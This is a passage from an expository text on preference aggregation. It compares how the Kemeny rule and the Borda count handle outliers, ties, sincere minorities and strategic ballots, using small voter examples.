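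Goibert and colleagues suggest reporting close items as tied. Their procedure starts from the Kemeny ranking and merges neighbouring groups if no pair within the merged group has a majority above a chosen limit. With a limit of 55%, the eleven ballots give a and b tied, with c below them. After the switched ballot, b is first, with a and c tied. Neither result reverses a strict preference in the other. In their experiments with four items, allowing ties greatly improved robustness on close profiles and raised the average Kendall tau distance only slightly. If the limit is raised far enough, however, all items are tied, and the ranking can't be attacked but also gives no information about their order.

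### Outliers and minorities

The opposing argument is that a method that ignores outliers also ignores minorities. Boehmer and colleagues note that the Kemeny rule always returns a ranking shared by a majority of voters, while the Borda count may not. In the five-voter example, this property leaves the two b>c>a voters with no influence on the result. That is desirable if their ballots are spam or faulty measurements, but if the ballots are sincere, the rule disregards the preferences of 40% of the voters.

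The Borda ranking b>a>c contradicts every voter on exactly one pair. The Kemeny ranking a>b>c agrees fully with three voters but contradicts the other two on two pairs each. A defender of the Borda count can therefore reasonably call its result a compromise rather than a failure to resist outliers.

However, the same ballots could be strategic. Suppose the two voters really prefer b>a>c. If they vote honestly, the positions add up to 7 for a and 8 for b, so a wins the Borda count. By moving a to the bottom, they raise its total to 9 and make b the winner. Their ballots are identical to those of a sincere minority, so any rule that uses only the ballots and protects that minority also rewards the exaggeration.
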